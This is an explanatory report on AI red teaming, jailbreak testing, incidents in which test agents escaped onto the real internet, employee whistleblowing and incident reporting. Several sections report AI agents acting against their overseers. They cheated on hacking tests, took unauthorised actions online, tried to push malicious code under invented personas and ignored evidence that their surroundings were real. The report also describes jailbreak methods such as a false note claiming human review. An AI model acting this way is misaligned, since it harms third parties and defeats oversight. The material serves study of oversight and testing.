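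In 2025, according to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biological safety red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and uses software on a customer's behalf. They submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company's engineers wrote fixes before launch. But OpenAI set those thresholds, and Ahmad and colleagues themselves think that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders.

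### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought harmless because other protections kept them from being exploited. Its testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combination worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The CAISI team needed its specialists in both ordinary computer security and AI agents to build the attack.

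From May to August that year, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer wants it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed product settings, enforced its rules more strictly and retrained some of its filters. The two teams met about once a week so the British testers could attack each repair. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger, because anyone developing a universal jailbreak would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them before they finished.

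Both institutes also attacked early versions of Anthropic's filters. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers got past one version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this flaw. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because blocking that one trick would have left similar ones available.

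These accounts come mostly from the companies, which chose what to include. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also credits the work with security improvements, but neither company has said how many of the reported flaws it left unfixed. The testers also had help that a criminal would not have, because Anthropic showed them its filters' scores as they worked and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws would have been hard for an outsider to find without that help, although finding them early still gives the company more time to fix them.

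Breaking a model has become harder, at least where companies have made the most effort. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The UK government described this as a change from minutes to several hours. Other safeguards on the same model may be much weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

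Models from different companies differ even more in how hard they are to jailbreak. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of jailbreaking each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold, and an attacker can choose the weakest model.

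Red teams also study what models do when nobody is trying to misuse them. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its Claude models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. A rival has the skill and a commercial reason to find faults,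 but it may be tactful if it expects the other company to publish on its own models the same day. The exercise covered models already on sale, so it could not have stopped a bad release, and OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the results came out.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Tests of Anthropic's filters show how much the result depends on who does the testing. Red teamers attacked an early version for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company invited the public to try a later version, which refused fewer innocent requests. In all, 339 people attacked it across 300,000 interactions. It held for five days, but then four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with what Anthropic considered a true universal jailbreak. Because the versions differed, the public test does not strictly refute the earlier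 result, but treating that result as proof of safety would have been overconfident.

Red-team results also depend on how success is defined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer Anthropic system. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. By that measure, an attack that extracted full answers to five would still count as a failure. Hours of testing also measure resistance only to the attacks that testers thought of, and new attacks keep appearing. A month after the paper, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

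A test's result can depend as much on computing power as on skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test in which AI agents tried to break into a simulated network. Raising each agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that score understated what the models could do.

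The result also depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking tests with a harness that condensed its earlier work, which kept the important details available during a long task. Attackers can build harnesses too. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, then wrote software that applied it automatically at every step of a longer attack. A tester who only typed questions into a chat window might have concluded the safeguards were much stronger than they were.

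Poor tests can overstate a model's capabilities as well as understate them. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

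There is little official guidance on how hard a red team should try before it reports that a system withstood its attacks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain and the United States, wrote *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* warns that evaluators can misjudge a model's abilities if they don't try hard enough to draw them out, but it covers only automated tests and expressly excludes red teaming.

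### What a test report should disclose

Readers can allow for a test's limits only if the report describes them. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose six things, as far as security and confidentiality permit.

| The report should state | The mistake this helps readers avoid |
|---|---|
| The claim under test: the most a model can do, how models compare, or how well safeguards hold | Taking a comparison under equal conditions for the limit of a model's ability |
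| What the tasks involved | Applying the result to skills or failures that nobody tested |
| The model, its settings, tools and harness, and the safeguards in place | Assuming that the result holds for a different version of the product |
| The budget: attempts, tokens, time and money | Thinking an attack impractical because it usually fails |
| How the testers tried to draw out the behaviour | Mistaking a feeble attack for a strong defence |
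| How they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance | Taking the score at face value |

The budget matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the average cost of one success is *c*/*p*. At $5 an attempt, even an attack that works only 2% of the time costs an average of $250 per success. But OpenAI also warns that testers who allow themselves an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate a danger. A useful report says which attacker the test was meant to represent and why that attacker could afford the budget.

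OpenAI wrote these recommendations for people who test its models, among others, and they serve the company's interest in not being misjudged. They are still sensible, and several would make its own models look more dangerous. The playbook leaves for further work the question of how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. Its list of disclosures omits who paid for the test and who approved the report, so readers also need the kind of information that the AI Evaluator Forum asks its members to give. OpenAI has since helped to found the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the foundation will turn general standards into practical criteria for assessors.

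### Researchers nobody invited

Uninvited researchers sign up as customers and have to accept the company's terms of service. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that these terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, these bans could cover any test that sends a model thousands of questions. Research can also look like an attack. UK AISI's testers set off many warnings while testing OpenAI's safeguards, and could continue because the company had switched off its account bans for them. An uninvited researcher who did the same would probably lose their account.

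Companies do sometimes ban outside investigators or threaten them with legal action. Around the start of 2024 the image company Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist who had shown that its generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Earlier, in 2020, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements with volunteers' help, and it disabled their accounts the following year. Even a few such cases can discourage others, because a doctoral student who depends on an account and cannot pay a lawyer has little to gain by testing what the terms allow. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer when several are affected.

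Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a group of 34 specialists in AI, security, law and policy, suggested three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They borrowed heavily from software security, where outsiders have reported bugs for decades.

Their first proposal is a standard flaw report. It would list the system, the time of the test, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and any policy it violates. For a bad answer, it would also include how often the answer appears. This matters more for AI than for most software because a model may give a dangerous reply once and then refuse the same request ten times. Without the frequency, a developer who tries the request once and gets a refusal might dismiss the report.

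The second is for every developer to run a disclosure programme with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the programme's rules. Researchers could report anonymously and follow what happened to their report, which an ordinary company email address does not allow. Some companies already paid "bug bounties", rewards for reporting flaws, but often only for security problems. Longpre and colleagues want programmes to cover other dangers and failures of trustworthiness too. To be useful, a safe harbour also has to cover bans, because a promise not to sue does not keep a researcher's account open. If the company decides whether a researcher broke the rules, someone with an embarrassing finding may still hesitate to report it.

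The third is a coordination centre for flaws that affect many systems. A trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, and the person who discovers it cannot know every company that uses a vulnerable model. The centre would pass the report to model developers, app makers and public agencies, and would decide how long to wait before telling the public. It would have to guard its files well, because working attacks on unfixed flaws would be very useful to criminals.

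Several of the group's members work for organisations such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run disclosure programmes for companies and would gain from more of them. The problem they describe is still real. Nicholas Carlini, another member, had already complained that researchers had nowhere to report flaws in AI systems.

Of these proposals, companies have adopted bounties most widely. Anthropic gave $55,000 in prizes to people who beat its filters in the public challenge. It says its bounty programmes produce a large volume of varied reports, but it relies on specialist teams for subtler attacks. OpenAI has offered prizes for breaking its biological safeguards. These contests mostly reward the kinds of jailbreak the company has asked for, so someone who finds that a chatbot gives bad advice to suicidal users may still have no obvious programme to submit it to.

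The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has advanced safe harbour. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, whether by legal means such as lawsuits or technical means such as account bans. But the promise seems to have been written for evaluators who apply to the company for access, so it may not protect someone who has signed up as a customer. In September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the methods for disclosing software flaws would work for flaws in AI safeguards. There still seems to be no centre that reports flaws to every affected company.

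### When testing causes harm

Testers checking whether a model can break into computers often switch off the safeguards that would stop it from trying. In July 2026 two organisations that test models for frontier developers found that models in such tests had acted against real people and companies.

In the first case, UK AISI challenged AI agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

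UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Nobody had told them what else they could and could not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough.

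The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. But no one had been watching the test itself, so the agents had up to three days before anyone intervened. UK AISI told OpenAI about its model's part on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026).

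The second case involved an accidental internet connection in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for leading developers. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, in which Claude got into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one test, the name of an invented company happened to match a real website, and Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data.

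Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July that its models had been affected too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta's models had also been affected, which meant that a fault at one popular tester had exposed three developers.

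Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why nobody noticed sooner. The company usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. Logs of hacking tests are also full of suspicious activity even when everything goes to plan. Anthropic's search for incidents missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August in a set of records the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

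Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". UK AISI did have monitoring that eventually raised an alarm, but neither organisation had a system that could stop an agent as it left the test.

The accidents also exposed a weakness that planned tests had missed. In July Anthropic described the Irregular cases as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation and instead blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in Mythos 5, which had ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model generally carried on until they made the evidence unmistakable. Anthropic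 acknowledged that its testing before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one.

In Anthropic's simulated replay, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of the test.

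UK AISI now requires a reason for every internet connection, and is adding live monitoring, along with checks that each task has a permitted solution. Irregular has expanded its manual review of logs and set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. Anthropic has set security requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without safeguards, and OpenAI has promised to review how it approves such tests.

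These precautions have drawbacks for scrutiny. A model without internet access may do worse than a real attacker's would, so the test may underestimate the danger. Security requirements also give developers more say over who tests their models and how. A large institute can afford monitoring staff and isolated networks, but a small research group may not be able to, and could lose its access despite doing nothing wrong. Scaling the requirements to the power of the model and the safeguards removed would exclude fewer small groups, since a team checking a chatbot's medical advice does not need the same precautions as one teaching an agent to break into a network.

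## What can employees reveal, and what protects them?

Outsiders learned how loosely OpenAI had been watching its test runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a further passage in which the employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

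### What only insiders see

No test of the model could have uncovered this objection, because an overruled objection leaves no trace in a model's answers. It also seems to have been sensible. OpenAI said in October that its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). But OpenAI knew by then what it was looking for, so the replay doesn't prove that better monitoring at the time would have stopped the agents.

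Employees may also know about incidents their company has not disclosed. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Later reports revealed that its agents had also been involved in incidents at a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complains that OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman has said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch and his two co-authors are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers, but their opinion doesn't affect the dates of the disclosures.

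Insiders can also compare what a company says in public with what it does. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, but Koch points out that the company did not monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after it had caught them breaking out of their confinement. At the time, only someone at OpenAI could have known that this monitoring was missing.

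Employees can be wrong about what they see. An engineer who finds one monitor switched off may not know that another team is watching the same model in a different way. A good reporting system lets that engineer speak up early and has someone with a wider view check the claim.

### Three disputes at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. Such a promise forbids true criticism as well as false, so it would have stopped the people best placed to warn the public from doing so.

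Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that June. Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. The company will not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away money that an employee has earned because of such criticism.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
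3. Staff can discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The second dispute concerned Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in The Currency, the company told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety, and that she lost her job within weeks of objecting to the launch.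 The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but the company could also have dismissed her then because of a well-founded complaint, and no public evidence settles which account is right.

The third dispute became public on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three members of its safety team. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a letter disputing this, and each gave an account of the dismissal:

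- **Tomek Korbak** worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
- **Mikita Balesni** had also worked on the investigation, and was negotiating a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Balesni says OpenAI gave the reason that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
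- **Jasmine Wang**, a programme manager, says the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had granted her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it, but they had not done so. By her account she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

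Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says the company suspected a leak of model designs, and mentions the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, so the setting alone is weak evidence of a leak. OpenAI has published no evidence of what the three shared. On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked it for that information, and for a promise not to fire staff who share safety concerns.

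Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside scrutiny harder. An auditor who interviews staff needs them to answer freely and to mention things the auditor did not know to ask about. If employees believe Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, the next contact person may give only approved answers. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving external auditors less access.

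### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but private-sector workers are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws cover only reports that somebody has broken the law, but New York also protects people who report a serious danger to public health or safety.

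That leaves out many of the dangers that the signatories of *A Right to Warn* had in mind. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who warned a government body that a model might escape from its test environment, as happened in July. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. To be safe, they would have had to find a statute that the company was violating, an odd requirement for a machine-learning engineer with an urgent warning.

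### What California's SB 53 protects

California's older whistleblower law protects employees in any industry who report illegal conduct. SB 53, signed in September 2025, expanded what employees at frontier developers can report by turning some of the companies' promises into legal duties. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also report certain incidents to the state. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken one of these rules can tell the authorities, and can sue if the company retaliates.

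SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. These "covered employees" are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by LawAI, a group that studies AI law, explains that it is uncertain whom this phrase covers. A court might include everyone in information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. It might equally include only the few members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the protection.

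The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
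- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would therefore not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. If a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the danger does not count at any scale. The employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, but few people can estimate the damage from a new kind of failure well enough to know whether it meets the threshold. This part of the law would not have covered Beiermeister's objections to erotica in ChatGPT.

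Under SB 53, covered employees can take their concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and safety nonprofits are not on the list, so the law would not obviously protect an employee who sent a warning to METR.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the stronger "reasonable cause" standard to sue if the company discovers who they are and punishes them.

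The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of the total. Other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. An employee's lawsuit is a greater deterrent, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating.

Contractors get none of these protections, although AI companies often hire them for red teaming and safety evaluations. LawAI thinks that some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as employees. Outside evaluators have no protection either, even for taking part in a government investigation. An evaluator who discovers that a developer has misled the state may have to choose between keeping quiet and risking a lawsuit and the loss of future access.

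If the two OpenAI employees had taken their warning to the Attorney General, their protection would probably have depended on what OpenAI had promised. If its framework committed it to monitoring models during tests, the lapse could have been a violation that any employee was free to report. Otherwise they would have needed to be covered employees with reason to fear a catastrophe, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might well have been too small to qualify. A vague framework therefore leaves a developer's staff with fewer violations to report.

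### Federal proposals and the EU's channel

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. An employee could report a danger to public health, public safety or national security without identifying a broken law or estimating likely deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. This version also covered contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. When Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the three in August, none had become law.

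Federal legislation could also remove state protections. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden state AI laws for three years. If a clause like that covered SB 53's employment provisions, staff in California could lose protection unless the federal replacement was at least as strong.

Since November 2025, the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has accepted reports, including anonymous ones, of suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has banned retaliation against people who make these reports. It protects contractors as well as employees, and also relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves relatives out, because couples in the San Francisco Bay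 Area often both work in AI.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees; only "covered" ones for dangers that break no law | Violations, and dangers above the catastrophic threshold | In force |
| Grassley's bill and the defence amendment | AI employees, and contractors under the amendment | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers | Proposed; not law in August 2026 |
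| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors and connected relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for AI since August 2026 |

The European rules still cover only reports about breaches of the law. This is less limiting than in most American states, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. However, national courts enforce the directive, so a researcher employed in California could write to the AI Office but would probably struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal.

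### Secrets, mistakes and grudges

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. A rival could use a description of a new training method without stealing the model, and an employee who is sincere about safety may misjudge which details are sensitive. These risks are a strong argument against protecting every disclosure regardless of who receives it, but a much weaker one against letting more employees report more kinds of danger to a government office, which can be required to keep the information secret. The office would need secure systems and technical staff, and LawAI doubts that California's agencies yet have the expertise to assess AI risks.

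Whether to protect employees who go public is a harder question. *A Right to Warn* calls for protecting them when other routes have failed, and the EU directive does so in limited circumstances, including some where the authorities have not acted in time. A similar rule for American AI companies would be reasonable if it did not cover the disclosure of details that would help someone copy a model or build a weapon. The public can usually understand that a company has ignored a warning without learning how the model works.

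Lowering the threshold for reports would also produce more mistaken ones, which would take up officials' time. But a mistaken confidential report harms the company far less than a mistaken newspaper story, and worried employees may go to a newspaper if no office will take their report. Government employees have worked under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades. Companies can prevent some mistaken reports by telling staff when they have already reported an incident to the state.

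An employee who expects to be fired might make a report to claim retaliation later. California deals with this by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A company with good records of real misconduct should be able to prove this, but one that invented a reason afterwards would struggle to. Some managers will still put off a justified dismissal for fear of a lawsuit. The rule still seems justified, because without it the employee would have to prove the company's motive using evidence that the company holds.

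### Retaliation and rewards in other fields

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, also gave employees who report fraud at public companies what many scholars considered unusually strong protection. But when law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 government decisions from the Act's first three years in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), he found that only 3.6% of employees won at the initial stage and 6.5% on appeal. Some of the claims were surely weak, but Moberly also blamed officials for reading the Act narrowly and sometimes misapplying it. A phrase as unclear as "covered employee" could be read just as narrowly.

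After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act added rewards for whistleblowers. Those whose information leads to more than $1 million in securities penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Dyck and colleagues' figures for health care suggest that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing, although health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

The same formula would offer little to AI researchers. Even 30% of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty is $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. If a danger broke no law, there would be no penalty to share. Rewards for AI whistleblowers would therefore need larger fines or a separate fund, and a fund would need a way to decide how much to pay for a warning that prevented harm. Protecting what employees have already earned is simpler. A law could bar companies from cancelling vested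 equity because its owner criticised their safety practices, and could void any agreement that allowed them to do so.

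## How are AI incidents reported, and who learns from the reports?

Harm that has already happened is easier to prove than a danger an employee warns about, but the people who could prevent a repeat may still never hear of it. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared how regulators and public databases define, record and analyse AI incidents, and found little consistency.

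### From an event to a warning

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarise patients' records, and one summary leaves out an allergy to penicillin. A nurse who happens to know the patient stops the injection in time. Other hospitals use the same system, and a similar omission could kill a patient there. Those hospitals will get a warning only if the case goes through six steps.

Someone first has to notice the problem. The nurse noticed it by luck, and software would not reliably do better. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Even the people harmed may not notice. For example, a woman rejected by a hiring system cannot tell from her own case that it rejects women more often than men.

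The nurse then has to decide that the event counts as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database would accept it, because its definition includes an alleged "near harm event". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, and this patient was not harmed. The nurse may also blame a careless colleague, not knowing that an AI system wrote the summary.

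Filing a report takes time and may bring trouble, since a manager could ask why the staff trusted the summaries. The staff may also not know where to send it. The hospital bought the system from a software company, which may have built it on another company's model, and a report sent to one company may not reach the other. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. Some of the others may have channels that their frameworks don't mention.

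Whoever receives incident reports has to sort through many of them, and some are trivial or mistaken. AI has no standard severity scale, so a case that one company treats as urgent could wait weeks for review at another.

To find the cause, an analyst needs to know which version of the model wrote the summary, what instructions it received, and whether anyone had recently changed the settings. The model may have overlooked the allergy, or the hospital's software may have cut off the page that listed it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme for analyzing incidents that involve AI agents. Analysts look for causes in the system itself (such as its training data), its circumstances (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document), and its errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). They need detailed logs to do this, which a hospital may have deleted to protect patients' privacy.

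Finally, the lesson has to reach the other hospitals, the software company and the model's developer, and a database entry doesn't help a hospital that never checks the database.

If, for illustration, 70% of cases survived each of the six steps, and the steps were independent, only 0.7⁶ = 12% would end in a warning. Making one step perfect would raise this to just 17%. A common fault would be more likely to lead to a warning than these numbers suggest, because it produces many reports and only one has to get through, whereas a rare fault may produce only one report.

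### What public databases count

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit cases, often from the news, and ranks submitters on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. Neither needs a developer's cooperation, so a company cannot keep an embarrassing case out by staying silent. Anyone can read the entries to check whether something similar has gone wrong before, or to find kinds of failure that a developer's own tests did not anticipate.

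Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The OECD's monitor shows much higher totals, partly because software gathers its cases. Neither figure measures how often AI fails, because the number on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful failures per use × share of those failures that someone records.

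The database's count rose by 55% in a year, but this doesn't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous, because nobody knows what share of incidents is recorded or whether that share changed. If the share stayed the same and people used AI twice as much in 2025, failures per use fell by 22%, but if use rose by only a quarter, they rose by 24%. Totals for past years also change as people submit older cases, which is presumably why the AI Index first reported 123 incidents for 2023 and a year later published figures that implied 149.

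News coverage is also an uneven sample of what goes wrong. A chatbot that swears at a customer makes a better story than a benefits system that underpays thousands of people by a few pounds each. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to count repeated failures either. A faulty model that wrongly refuses 10,000 loans could appear as one incident or as 10,000. The AI Incident Database has several schemes for classifying its entries, but nobody has applied any scheme to all of them, so even a claim about the most common type of incident may be unreliable.

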